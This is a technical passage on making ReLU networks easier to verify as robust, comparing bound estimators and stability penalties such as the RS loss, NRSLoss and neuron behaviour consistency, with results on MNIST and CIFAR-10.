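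Linear-relaxation bounds, such as the two-line bounds of α,β-CROWN, do so too. In the example, the upper edge of the triangle gives a₂ ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x, and hence

z₃ ≤ (x + 2) + (0.5 − 0.5x) = 2.5 + 0.5x

This is at most 3, which is exact. The lower line can be a₂ ≥ αz₂ for any slope α from 0 to 1, and it gives

z₃ ≥ (x + 2) + α(0.5 − x)

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 2 + 0.5α. A fixed slope of 0 gives a lower bound of 2, while the best slope, 1, gives the exact value of 2.5. Optimizing the slopes adds a second optimization inside each training step. In larger networks, even the best slopes usually leave some error in the bounds.

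### How far interval bounds err

Xiao and colleagues compared the numbers of unstable neurons counted using naive intervals, improved intervals, and the verifier on MNIST networks with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 neurons. In the first layer, all three counts agree, as expected. In the second layer of the ε = 0.1 control network, which they trained without the stability penalty, the verifier finds 185.30 unstable neurons per image. Improved intervals give 185.96 and naive intervals 188.44, so even the naive count is less than 2% too high.

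The third layer is different. These are its average counts of unstable neurons in the three control networks:

| Radius ε | Verifier | Improved intervals | Naive intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.73 | 43.40 | 69.96 |
| 0.2 | 37.92 | 48.88 | 69.75 |
| 0.3 | 40.74 | 46.00 | 48.27 |

At ε = 0.1, naive intervals classify 70 of the 100 neurons as unstable, while the verifier finds about 32. Improved intervals overestimate the count by 37%. The relative errors are much smaller over the whole network, because most of the unstable neurons are in the second layer. The verifier finds 278 unstable neurons in total, compared with 291 for improved intervals and 320 for naive ones.

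The verifier's counts are probably upper limits as well, although Xiao and colleagues call them exact. They ran the verifier with its default setting, which computes bounds by linear programming. If the counts are upper limits, the intervals err by somewhat more than the table shows.

### Two opposite errors

Sampled values always lie inside a neuron's true range, so sampling an image's region can make an unstable neuron look stable, but never the reverse. The penalty then misses some unstable neurons, which the verifier still has to handle. Interval and relaxation bounds always contain the true range, so their only possible error is to make a stable neuron look unstable. The penalty then also acts on some stable neurons, which restricts the network without reducing the verifier's work.

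Serra and colleagues measured one kind of sampling error in estimating stability over all valid inputs. Between 32% and 42% of neurons, depending on the dataset, kept one state throughout the training set, and about 1% of those changed state on the test set. But the test set is also a sample of ordinary images, so perturbed images might switch many more.

Evidence on loose bounds comes from networks that Xiao and colleagues trained with the penalty, using either improved or naive intervals:

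| Dataset and radius | Intervals in training | Clean accuracy | Provable accuracy | Unstable neurons | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | Improved | 98.10% | 89.79% | 108.4 | 1.13 s |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Naive | 98.08% | 85.54% | 217.2 | 8.50 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Improved | 61.12% | 45.93% | 234.3 | 13.50 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Naive | 57.83% | 44.44% | 170.1 | 6.30 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Improved | 40.45% | 20.27% | 54.2 | 22.33 s |
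| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Naive | 46.19% | 18.90% | 277.8 | 33.63 s |

On MNIST, clean accuracy was almost identical, but training with naive intervals left twice as many unstable neurons, more than the 198.3 in the control network trained without any penalty. Accuracy under a PGD attack also fell, from 93.14% to 91.68%. A plausible explanation is that much of the penalty acted on neurons that were already stable.

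On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, naive intervals led to fewer unstable neurons and faster solves, but they lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and also reduced provable accuracy. This is what one would expect if loose bounds make the penalty too strict.

At 8/255 the pattern reverses, and the network trained with naive intervals is more accurate on clean images and much less stable, so looseness alone doesn't explain all the results. The CIFAR-10 runs also used different batch sizes for the two methods. The paper lists only one penalty weight per dataset and radius, so it is unclear whether Xiao and colleagues tuned the weight separately for naive intervals. Still, provable accuracy was higher with improved intervals in all three settings.

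### Training time and memory

Computing naive intervals adds roughly the work of one or two forward passes. Tsay trained networks with two to five hidden layers of 25 neurons each, using Xiao and colleagues' penalty on naive intervals, and total training time was 1.5 to 2.4 times the baseline. The ratio tended to grow with depth. Tsay needs only one set of bounds per training step, for the whole input domain, whereas robustness training needs one per image. But adversarial training already makes several passes per batch to find its perturbed inputs, so the bounds may add relatively little to its total time.

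Improved intervals take more computation and much more memory than naive ones. Computing them for layer k takes on the order of k matrix products, so computing them for all d layers takes on the order of d². These products multiply matrices by matrices, whereas the naive method multiplies a matrix by a vector. They must also be computed separately for each image, because different neurons are active around different images. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues used a batch size of 16 with improved intervals and 128 with naive ones. They used naive intervals for their larger, six-layer networks because of memory limits.

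Linear relaxations can require even more computation. When Xu and colleagues combined Xiao and colleagues' penalty with bounds that used optimized slopes, training a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons took more than five times as long. Most of the other estimators added little time. On a convolutional network, linear-relaxation bounds required too much computation to train with that penalty, even with fixed slopes.

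Solving linear programs also slows training considerably, even for tiny networks. Tsay tested a different penalty that requires solving a linear program for each training point in a sample. Each program took only milliseconds to solve, but training took 4.5 to 11 times as long as the baseline.

### Counting unstable neurons after training

After training, slower and more precise methods become practical. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) proves that deciding whether a single ReLU is stable is NP-hard, so an exact count of stable neurons may take a long time in the worst case. The paper uses CROWN, which computes linear-relaxation bounds on a GPU, to find many of the stable neurons quickly.

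A MILP solver can settle the remaining neurons by minimizing and maximizing each one's pre-activation, with all the earlier ReLUs encoded exactly. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the solver produces valid bounds as it runs, so it can stop early. To count stable neurons, it can stop work on a neuron once a bound shows that the neuron keeps one sign or once it has found inputs that give both signs.

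Serra and colleagues avoid solving separate problems for every neuron. Their algorithm, ISA, works as follows:

1. Run the training set through the network and cross off every neuron that is on for some images and off for others.
2. Use a MILP solver to find a valid input that puts as many of the remaining neurons as possible into a state not yet observed.
3. Cross off the neurons that this input shows to be unstable, and search again.
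4. When the solver proves that no such input exists, all the remaining neurons are stable.

In the median case, ISA was 83 times faster on MNIST and 183 times faster on CIFAR-10 than an earlier method that handled neurons one by one. But when Serra and colleagues increased the size of their networks, most MNIST runs exceeded three hours at around two layers of 800 neurons or five layers of 100. For local robustness, the same search could cover the small box around a test image instead of the whole input domain, but it would require a separate run for each image.

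The verifier's own count of unstable neurons may be more useful for predicting verification time than an exact count, because it includes stable neurons that the verifier can't prove stable. Existing verifiers did not report this number, so Xu and colleagues modified one, NeuralSAT, to record it. Counts from verifiers with different bounds are not directly comparable, since a lower count may come from tighter bounds rather than better training.

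### Choosing an estimator

The best estimator depends on the network. Using the penalty of Xiao and colleagues, Xu and colleagues got the largest increase in stable neurons without losing accuracy from naive intervals on a network with two hidden layers, and from symbolic intervals on one with six. This is consistent with naive intervals loosening with depth, though two networks are weak evidence. Batch values were also among the best choices for some combinations of verifier and problem, even though they measure the wrong kind of switching, so an estimator can evidently push the weights in a useful direction even when its count is wrong.

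A reasonable approach is to start with naive intervals, do a short training run, and then compare how many neurons in each layer the intervals and the final verifier classify as unstable on a few hundred held-out images. If the counts are close, naive intervals are sufficient. If the intervals give much higher counts in the later layers, improved or symbolic intervals are a better choice, as long as memory still allows a workable batch size. Sampled values are suitable only if intervals take too much time or memory, and the result should be judged by the verifier's count because the count from samples may be too low. Optimized slopes are usually better left to the verifier, which computes them once per image instead of at every training step.

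## The ReLU stability loss

Once training has computed bounds l and u for a neuron, it needs a loss term that is high when the neuron is unstable and low when it is stable. Gradient descent can then reduce this term together with the classification loss.

### From signs to a smooth penalty

A neuron is stable when the lower and upper bounds on its input, l and u, have the same sign, so an obvious candidate for the loss is −sign(l)·sign(u), summed over all neurons. Each term is 1 for an unstable neuron and −1 for a stable one, except when a bound is exactly zero. Minimizing this loss would therefore minimize the number of unstable neurons.

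Gradient descent cannot use the product sign(u)·sign(l) because the sign function is flat on both sides of zero. If a neuron has bounds l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, raising l to −0.49 leaves the product at −1. The gradient is therefore zero, even though raising l brings the neuron closer to being stable.

Xiao and colleagues replace the product with a smooth function:

F = −tanh(1 + ul)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so F is close to 1 when ul is very negative and close to −1 when ul is large and positive. The ReLU stability (RS) loss is the sum of F over all neurons.

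Adding 1 inside the tanh moves the steepest point of the curve from ul = 0 to ul = −1, where the neuron is unstable. F has a slope of −1 there, but only −0.07 at ul = 1. Without the added 1, the slope would be −0.42 at both points, and training would push on stable neurons as hard as on unstable ones.

### The training objective

Xiao and colleagues combine the RS loss with adversarial training and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and drives many of them towards zero. Written as one formula, training minimizes

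average over images of [ L(x*, y) + λ Σᵢ F(uᵢ, lᵢ) ] + μ Σ |w|

Here x* is the perturbed image that adversarial training finds, y is the correct label and L is the classification loss. The values lᵢ and uᵢ bound neuron i over the region around the original image. The constants λ and μ weight the two penalties, and λ is the same for every neuron. The default settings in *relu stable* (2019), the code that Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues released with their paper, combine the same three terms.

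The values of λ are small, for instance 0.00012 on MNIST at ε = 0.1, but λ multiplies a sum over the network's 4,804 ReLUs. Each ReLU contributes between −1 and 1, so the whole penalty can range from about −0.58 to 0.58. Tsay averages F over the neurons instead. For this network, λ would have to be 4,804 times larger to have the same effect, so values of λ from different papers are not directly comparable.

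The same term works for other kinds of network. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) uses it to speed up verifying networks that run auctions. It uses interval bounds in training and tighter bounds in the verifier.

### Gradients

The derivative of tanh is sech², which equals 1 − tanh² and is always positive. By the chain rule,

∂F/∂u = −l sech²(1 + ul)

∂F/∂l = −u sech²(1 + ul)

For an unstable neuron, l is negative and u is positive, so F increases as u increases and decreases as l increases. Gradient descent therefore lowers u and raises l, bringing both bounds closer to zero.

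The gradient with respect to each bound is proportional to the size of the other bound, so the bound nearer to zero has the larger gradient. With a lower bound l = −0.5 and an upper bound u = 1.5, the derivative is −1.41 with respect to l and 0.47 with respect to u. This is helpful because l needs to rise by only 0.5 to make the neuron stable, while u would have to fall by 1.5.

A change in the neuron's bias b shifts both bounds by the same amount, so its derivative is the sum of the two:

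∂F/∂b = −(l + u) sech²(1 + ul)

Gradient descent raises the bias if l + u is positive and lowers it if l + u is negative, so the interval moves towards the side of zero where most of it already lies. If the interval is symmetric about zero, as with bounds of −1 and 1, the loss's gradient with respect to the bias is zero.

Another way to write F uses the interval's midpoint c = (l + u)/2 and half-width r = (u − l)/2. Since ul = c² − r²,

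F = −tanh(1 + c² − r²)

Training can therefore lower F by moving the midpoint away from zero or by narrowing the interval. The neuron is stable once |c| is at least r.

These are the values of F for four neurons:

| Bounds l and u | State | ul | F | Slope of F in ul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 1.5 | unstable | −0.75 | −0.245 | −0.94 |
| −2 and 0 | stable-inactive | 0 | −0.762 | −0.42 |
| −2 and 3 | unstable | −6 | 1.000 | −0.0002 |
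| 0.5 and 2 | stable-active | 1 | −0.964 | −0.07 |

The neuron with bounds of −2 and 0 is already stable, but the slope is still −0.42, so gradient descent keeps lowering u. This creates a safety margin that helps the neuron stay stable as the weights change during training, and also around images it was not trained on. The effect weakens as the margin grows.

### Weaknesses of the function

The formula has several weaknesses that follow from its algebra alone. How much they matter in a trained network depends on that network's bounds.

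Very unstable neurons get almost no gradient. The neuron with bounds of −2 and 3 has the highest penalty in the table but the smallest slope, about 5,000 times smaller than that of the neuron with bounds of −0.5 and 1.5. Raising λ does not correct this imbalance, because it multiplies every neuron's gradient by the same factor.

Neurons with wide intervals are the most affected. Once ul falls below −3, the slope's magnitude is less than about 0.07. A neuron whose interval has a half-width of 1 never reaches that point. With a half-width of 10, an unstable neuron stays above −3 only if one of its bounds is within about 0.15 of zero, so the slope is useful only when the neuron is already almost stable. Interval widths compound from layer to layer, so very small slopes are more likely in deep networks, especially with naive interval arithmetic.

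Tsay objects that the RS loss does not account for a neuron's distance to stability, meaning how far the nearer bound is from zero. For example, neurons with bounds (−0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, 12) are all 0.5 from stability, and each would become stable if its bias rose by that amount. The loss's gradient with respect to the bias has magnitude 0, 0.94 and 0.002 respectively, so only the second neuron is pushed substantially toward stability.

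The flat part of the curve may also help the classifier keep useful unstable neurons. Because F never exceeds 1, leaving a neuron very unstable adds at most 2λ to the loss compared with making it safely stable. If the classifier depends on a few neurons that switch over a wide range, training can keep them for a small fixed increase in loss, whereas a penalty that grew without limit would push hardest on those neurons.

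F also depends on the scale of the pre-activations, although stability does not. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number k, and dividing its outgoing weights by k, leaves the function of the network unchanged. The bounds are multiplied by k, so ul is multiplied by k². For the neuron with bounds of −0.5 and 1.5, this gives:

| Scale k | Bounds | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 and 0.15 | −0.758 |
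| 1 | −0.5 and 1.5 | −0.245 |
| 2 | −1 and 3 | 0.964 |
| 4 | −2 and 6 | 1.000 |

All four versions are unstable on the same inputs and pass the same values to the next layer. Training could therefore reduce the RS loss by scaling neurons down, without making verification easier. The L1 penalty limits this because the outgoing weights grow as the incoming weights shrink, and at k = 0.1 the outgoing weights are ten times as large.

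F also falls when an interval shrinks around zero, even though the neuron stays unstable. F is 0 for bounds of −1 and 1 but −0.757 for bounds of −0.1 and 0.1, almost the same as for a stable neuron with bounds of −2 and 0. The gradients in l and u become small as both bounds approach zero, so the loss then does little to make the neuron stable. Narrowing the interval tightens the triangle relaxation, but the MILP still needs a binary variable for the neuron. If the narrowing comes only from rescaling the weights, the larger outgoing weights cancel the gain in tightness.

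The RS loss can fall while the number of unstable neurons rises. Two neurons with bounds (−2, 0) and (−2, 3) have a total loss of 0.238, and one of them is unstable. If both neurons instead have bounds (−0.5, 1.5), the total falls to −0.490, but both are unstable. Developers should therefore track the number of unstable neurons as well as the loss.

Finally, the bounds in the formula hold for only one perturbation radius. Liu and colleagues point out that they shift when the radius changes, which can make verification less efficient. The RS loss at ε = 0.1 encourages stability at ε = 0.2 only through the small slope that remains for neurons already stable at ε = 0.1.

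### How training can change the bounds

The bias moves the midpoint of a neuron's interval without changing its width, while the incoming weights affect both. Let mₖ and dₖ be the midpoint and half-width of the interval for input k. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, write interval arithmetic in this form:

c = b + Σ wₖmₖ

r = Σ |wₖ|dₖ

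Differentiating F shows that descent changes wₖ in proportion to

c·mₖ − r·sign(wₖ)·dₖ

The c·mₖ term moves the neuron's midpoint away from zero. The other term shrinks the weight, acting like an L1 penalty that is stronger for inputs that vary more within the region.

The neuron z = x₁ − x₂ from the first section is unstable around the image (0.5, 0.45) at ε = 0.1, with bounds of −0.15 and 0.25. One step of gradient descent on F alone, with a step size of 1, changes w₁ from 1 to 1.004, w₂ from −1 to −0.962 and the bias from 0 to 0.044. The new bounds are about −0.083 and 0.310, so the lower bound moves almost halfway to zero.

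The same step also affects the neuron around every other image. Around (0.2, 0.6), where the neuron was stable-inactive, its upper bound rises from −0.2 to −0.135, which brings it closer to becoming unstable. Because all images share the same weights, training has to find values that put some images' midpoints above zero and others below, with few near it. Changing the bias alone cannot do this, because it moves every midpoint in the same direction.

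Convolutional layers share parameters even more widely, since one filter applies the same weights and bias at every position in the image. The MNIST network of Xiao and colleagues has 4,804 ReLUs but only 148 biases in its hidden layers: 16 for the filters in the first convolutional layer, 32 for those in the second, and 100 for the fully connected layer. Changing one filter's bias shifts the intervals of 196 neurons in the first layer, or 49 in the second.

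Training can also narrow the intervals of later neurons by changing earlier layers. A neuron's bounds depend on all the layers before it, so the gradient of its penalty also updates their weights. If an earlier neuron becomes stable-inactive, it adds nothing to the width of any later interval. A stable-active neuron still passes on the variation in its inputs, although improved interval arithmetic can then cancel matching terms.

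Each of these changes also affects the classifier's output, so the rest of the network has to compensate. Suppose training raises a neuron's bias by 0.5 to make it active throughout the region. Where the neuron was already on, its output rises by 0.5, and the next layer's biases can cancel that increase. But no change to those biases can restore the bend at zero, where the neuron used to switch off. If the classifier relied on that bend inside the region, another neuron has to provide it, or accuracy may fall.

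### Why networks may have room for the penalty

Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that networks can remain very accurate under the RS loss because most are overparameterized, meaning that they have more parameters than the task requires. They note that many of their methods seem to compress networks into simpler forms, and they expect other model compression techniques to make verification even easier.

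Several results suggest that trained networks contain ReLUs they don't need. In one step of their procedure, Xiao and colleagues replaced ReLUs that were on for fewer than 10% of the training images with zero, and those off for fewer than 10% with the identity function. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, this reduced the average number of unstable neurons from 503 to 278, while clean accuracy fell from 98.99% to 98.94%. Serra and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with an L1 penalty weak enough not to reduce accuracy, and could then remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections without changing the output on any valid input. Li and colleagues found sparse subnetworks that matched both the clean and the certified accuracy of the full networks.

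If spare capacity is the reason, the penalty should reduce accuracy less in larger networks. The MNIST results at ε = 0.1 are consistent with this. The RS loss lowered clean accuracy by 0.26 percentage points in the small network and by 0.09 in a larger one with six layers. The support is weak because the difference between the two drops is only 17 test images out of 10,000, and the two networks used different interval methods in training.

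Stabilizing ReLUs seems more likely to reduce accuracy on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the RS loss lowered clean accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs. They also warn that weighting the RS loss too heavily can reduce the network's capacity. According to Liu and colleagues, strict constraints on the middle layers could be particularly harmful, because those layers contain more neurons and extract more complex features.

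Another possible explanation, which does not require spare parameters, is that the RS loss leaves most ReLUs useful. As the first section showed, a neuron that is stable around every image can still help tell the images apart. Xu and colleagues increased stability without losing accuracy, which fits either explanation.

The practical suggestion about compression has more support than the hypothesis behind it, since it is easier to test. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) examined fully connected networks with 896 neurons and about 50,000 connections. Complete verifiers could not finish most of these networks within ten minutes of processor time. Removing whole neurons helped every verifier in the study, and with some settings a verifier could finish every network within the limit. Removing individual weights helped only when the network was small and a large share of the weights, such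 as 90%, was removed.

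## Other ways to stabilize neurons in training

The RS loss has three main difficulties. It needs bounds on every neuron, it depends on the scale of the pre-activations, and it gives almost no gradient to very unstable neurons. To address these, some later methods change the formula, one needs no bounds, and others edit the network directly instead of adding a penalty.

According to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), earlier studies found that L1 regularization alone raises the share of stable neurons, though the RS loss raises it further.

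### NRSLoss and batch normalization

Many deep networks place a batch normalization layer between a neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU. If q is the weighted sum, the ReLU then receives

z = γ(q − m)/s + β

During training, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of q over the current batch. All the neurons of one convolutional filter share the learned channel weight γ and offset β.

Li and colleagues wanted to prune deep networks, meaning to remove many of their weights, and found that the pruned networks needed batch normalization to train properly. But the RS loss then had little effect. They give two reasons: the loss sends gradients to γ, which disturbs training, and batch normalization leaves the pre-activations little room to move. Their alternative, the normalized RS loss or NRSLoss, divides the product of the bounds by γ²:

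−tanh(1 + ul/γ²)

They also block the gradient from this loss to γ, which keeps training stable, especially in pruned networks.

Li and colleagues describe NRSLoss as essentially the RS loss applied to the bounds before batch normalization, and Xu and colleagues describe it in the same way. The algebra is slightly different. If q has the lower bound q₀ and γ is positive, then

l/γ = (q₀ − m)/s + β/γ

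The loss therefore acts on the normalized weighted sum, shifted by β/γ, and not on q itself.

This form removes one weakness of the RS loss, its dependence on scale. With batch normalization, multiplying a neuron's γ and β by a positive number k and dividing its outgoing weights by k rescales the neuron without changing the network's function. This multiplies both bounds by k, and therefore both ul and γ² by k², so NRSLoss stays the same.

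Li and colleagues also interpret γ as a measure of a channel's importance. For a neuron with bounds of −0.5 and 1.5, NRSLoss is 0.96 if γ is 0.5, −0.24 if γ is 1, and −0.67 if γ is 2. The penalty is thus highest for unstable neurons in unimportant channels, whereas the RS loss might constrain important neurons too much. But the rescaling above changes γ without changing what the neuron contributes, so γ alone can't measure importance. NRSLoss's independence from scale is a stronger reason to expect it to help.

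Li and colleagues tested the loss together with pruning. They trained a seven-layer network, removed the 20% of convolutional weights closest to zero, reset the others to their initial values and trained again. After 16 rounds, about 3% of the weights remained. They ran the branch-and-bound verifier β-CROWN on 200 test images, with a limit of 300 seconds per image, and reported results for the network from the round with the highest provable accuracy. They used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

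| Training | Dataset and radius | Pruning alone | With RS loss | With NRSLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 39.0% | 37.0% | 41.5% |
| Adversarial | SVHN, 2/255 | 31.0% | 25.2% | 33.5% |
| Adversarial | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 23.5% | 23.5% | 25.0% |
| Certified | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 73.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Certified | SVHN, 2/255 | 67.3% | 65.7% | 68.3% |
| Certified | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 50.1% | 46.3% | 51.2% |
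| Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.8% | 28.0% | 31.5% |

NRSLoss raised provable accuracy in all seven comparisons, while the RS loss never did. The largest gain was only 2.5 percentage points, or five of 200 images, and each adversarial result comes from a single training run. The certified results average five runs, but the runs with either loss used no weight decay, while those with pruning alone used a little.

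Most of the improvement came from pruning itself. On CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, pruning raised provable accuracy from 1.5% to 23.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.4% to 62.2%. Li and colleagues also added NRSLoss to HYDRA, a method that chooses weights to remove by their effect on a robustness loss. This helped on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but slightly lowered provable accuracy on SVHN.

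### Penalizing the distance to stability

NRSLoss keeps the tanh curve, so it still gives very little gradient to neurons with wide intervals. Tsay replaces the curve with the distance from zero to the nearer bound, averaged over all neurons:

min(max(−l, 0), max(u, 0))

This distance is zero for a stable neuron. For an unstable neuron, the gradient of the distance with respect to the bias has magnitude 1 regardless of the interval's width. The only exception is an interval exactly symmetric about zero, where the distance is the same in both directions.

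The formula's gradient becomes zero once a neuron is stable, so it doesn't encourage a safety margin as the RS loss does. The penalty still depends on scale, so training can lower it by shrinking an interval around zero without making the neuron stable.

Unlike the RS loss, the penalty also has no upper limit, so a classifier is penalized more for keeping a useful neuron that switches over a wide range. Tsay designed the penalty for bounds over the whole input domain. Bounds around a single image are narrower, so the balance between these effects may differ in robustness verification.

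### Neuron behaviour consistency

NRSLoss and the distance penalty still need bounds. Liu and colleagues instead check whether a neuron's pre-activation has the same sign at two inputs, the original image x and a neighbour x′ in the input region. If it does, they call the neuron consistent. Ideally, training would find the neighbour with the fewest consistent neurons and then change the weights to make more neurons consistent there.

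Counting signs gives no useful gradient, for the same reason as in the RS loss. Liu and colleagues therefore compare whole layers. If v and v′ are the vectors of pre-activations in a layer at x and x′, their cosine similarity is

cos(v, v′) = v·v′ / (|v||v′|)

It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The consistency score adds this up over the hidden layers and subtracts a term for the output:

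S(x, x′) = Σᵢ cos(vᵢ, vᵢ′)/gᵢ − KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted class probabilities differ between the two images. The constants gᵢ set the weight of each layer.

For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Pick a random neighbour x′ in the input region.
2. Compute the gradient of S with respect to the pixels of x′, and move x′ a small step in the direction that lowers S.
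3. If any pixel has left the region, move it back to the edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, ten times in total in the experiments.
5. Update the weights to lower the classification loss at x minus β·S(x, x′), where the constant β controls the strength of the penalty (and has nothing to do with batch normalization).

This is the same kind of search as in adversarial training and needs about as much computation, but the goal is to find a neighbour that changes the hidden layers and the output rather than one that raises the classification loss.

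The layer constants are gᵢ = 2^rᵢ, where rᵢ is the layer's rank by size, starting with the smallest. In a network with hidden layers of 3,136, 1,568 and 100 neurons, the cosine similarities therefore have weights of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Liu and colleagues reason that consistent behaviour in small layers helps to constrain the rest of the network, and they are concerned about strict constraints on large layers. Their test on a CIFAR-10 network supports this concern. When they gave every layer the same weight, the share of stable neurons rose from 62% to 67%, but clean accuracy fell from 69.5% to 68.1%.

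### What cosine similarity measures

A cosine similarity of exactly 1 means that v′ is a positive multiple of v, so every neuron keeps its sign. Lower values are much less informative about signs. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with pre-activations of 10 and 0.1 at x, and 10 and −0.1 at x′. The cosine similarity is 0.9998, although one of the two neurons has changed sign. If the pre-activations instead change from 1 and 10 to 10 and 1, the similarity is only 0.2, although neither neuron has changed sign.

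If v and v′ are scaled to length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos(v, v′). A neuron that switches sign crosses zero, so it contributes at least the square of its scaled value at x to that distance. With a similarity of 0.99, the neurons that switch can account for at most 2% of the squared length of v. This rules out switches by neurons with large pre-activations, but it doesn't limit how many neurons close to zero can switch, and those are the most likely to be unstable.

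Liu and colleagues give the range of cosine similarity as 0 to 1. Pre-activations can be negative, so their cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and it is −1 when every value changes sign but keeps its size. This makes little practical difference because training pushes the similarity towards 1.

The penalty may still stabilize neurons indirectly. Training can raise the similarity by making a layer's values change less within the region, relative to the length of the whole vector. Smaller changes leave fewer neurons close enough to zero to switch. But unlike the RS loss, the penalty does not specifically push those neurons away from zero. Liu and colleagues leave a fuller mathematical explanation to future work.

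Like random sampling, the search checks only a few points in the region, so it can miss inputs where a neuron switches. Following the gradient makes this less likely, but the verifier still has to prove stability with its own bounds.

### The MNIST results and the RS baseline

Liu and colleagues trained three networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared their method with the RS loss, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. TRADES is adversarial training with an added penalty on the difference between the predictions at x and x′, so it resembles neuron behaviour consistency without the hidden-layer terms. For MNIST, they ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 test images with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

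These are the results for M1, a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained at ε = 0.3 and verified at three radii:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Proved at 0.1 | Proved at 0.2 | Proved at 0.3 | Stable at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 99.0% | 96.6% | 89.5% | 29.4% | 6.2% |
| Adversarial | 98.2% | 95.0% | 86.7% | 35.5% | 40.7% |
| RS loss | 98.9% | 96.4% | 79.0% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| Behaviour consistency | 98.8% | 97.2% | 92.2% | 60.1% | 47.8% |

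The comparison with TRADES shows the effect of the hidden-layer terms most clearly. At ε = 0.3, neuron behaviour consistency doubled the share of images proved robust and raised the share of stable neurons from 6% to 48%, with almost the same clean accuracy. Accuracy under a PGD attack was slightly lower, at 91.3% against 93.1% for TRADES, so the gain came from easier verification, not greater robustness.

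The comparison with the RS loss is much less reliable. Xiao and colleagues trained a network at the same radius, with the same number of ReLUs in each layer, and proved 80.68% of test images robust using an older verifier and the same time limit. Even their control network, trained without the RS loss, reached 77.99%. Their RS network had about 101 unstable neurons per image, which means about 98% were stable. In Liu and colleagues' baseline, only 2.4% were stable, far fewer than in Liu and colleagues' own adversarially trained network. The two verifiers compute bounds differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

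Liu and colleagues state that they used the original paper's hyperparameters for the RS loss. They trained every network for 400 passes through the data with a batch size of 128, and used a learning rate of 0.0001 on MNIST. They do not mention the L1 penalty, the removal of small weights or the ReLU pruning that Xiao and colleagues combined with the RS loss. Without these, the weights may have stayed large enough to make the intervals very wide, which would leave the RS loss with almost no gradient. That would explain why nearly all the neurons remained unstable, although the experiments did not test this explanation.

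The baseline was also more accurate than Xiao and colleagues' network (98.9% against 97.33%), which suggests that the baseline was less strongly regularized. The experiment therefore supports the claim that neuron behaviour consistency makes networks easier to verify than adversarial training or TRADES does, but it does not show that the method is better than Xiao and colleagues' full procedure.

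The RS baseline did much better on Fashion-MNIST. On M2, which is about the same size as M1, the verifier proved 30.0% of images robust at ε = 0.3 for the RS network, compared with 17.4% for the network trained with neuron behaviour consistency. The two had nearly equal accuracy under attack, at 58.9% and 59.5%. The RS network was therefore easier to verify, even though only 12.6% of its neurons were stable, compared with 57.4% for the other network.

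The largest MNIST network, M3, has 48,064 ReLUs. At ε = 0.2, neuron behaviour consistency verified 46.3% of images, and no other method verified more than 2.3%. At ε = 0.3, the method verified none. Although 52.5% of the neurons were stable at that ε, M3 is so large that about 22,800 per image were still unstable, compared with about 2,500 in M1.

Liu and colleagues also combined the two penalties, training for 200 passes with the RS loss and then 200 more with both. At ε = 0.3, the verifier proved 79.4% of images robust on M1, but clean accuracy fell to 95.4%. On M3, it proved 38.9% robust, compared with none under either penalty alone, and clean accuracy was 98.8%. The combination may be worth trying on larger networks, though each result comes from one random seed.

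### Runs at similar clean accuracy

A network that gives up more accuracy is often easier to verify, so comparisons are fairer at similar clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues made such a comparison on CIFAR-10. They trained each network with the ordinary classification loss, and then continued training it with each method, choosing the settings so that clean accuracy fell into a fixed range. They trained and verified at ε = 2/255, using 200 test images and a limit of 180 seconds. Each cell gives the result for the RS loss first and for neuron behaviour consistency second:

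| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Proved | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 69.3% / 69.0% | 56.7% / 56.4% | 44.5% / 46.0% | 60.9% / 77.6% |
| C1 | 75.0% / 75.0% | 26.4% / 56.1% | 1.5% / 33.0% | 8.5% / 46.3% |
| C2 | 74.4% / 74.0% | 61.4% / 61.3% | 41.5% / 45.5% | 49.4% / 56.8% |
| C2 | 79.3% / 79.3% | 28.4% / 57.2% | 1.0% / 12.0% | 3.7% / 26.3% |
| C3 | 78.0% / 77.0% | 61.2% / 66.7% | 2.5% / 25.6% | 21.9% / 80.1% |
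| C3 | 83.7% / 83.3% | 30.3% / 61.0% | 0.0% / 1.0% | 0.1% / 5.6% |

C1 has about 165,000 parameters, C2 about 338,000, and C3 about 2.5 million. In the lower accuracy range, the two methods performed similarly on C1 and C2, where the number of images proved differed by three and eight. On C1, neuron behaviour consistency made many more neurons stable, but this mostly reduced the mean verification time, from 44.4 to 37.8 seconds on images that the verifier either proved or timed out on.

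C3 shows a clear advantage for neuron behaviour consistency, with about ten times as many images proved robust as with the RS loss. Greater robustness may explain part of this gain, since accuracy under attack was 5.5 points higher, but most of it must come from easier verification. Clean accuracy was one point lower.

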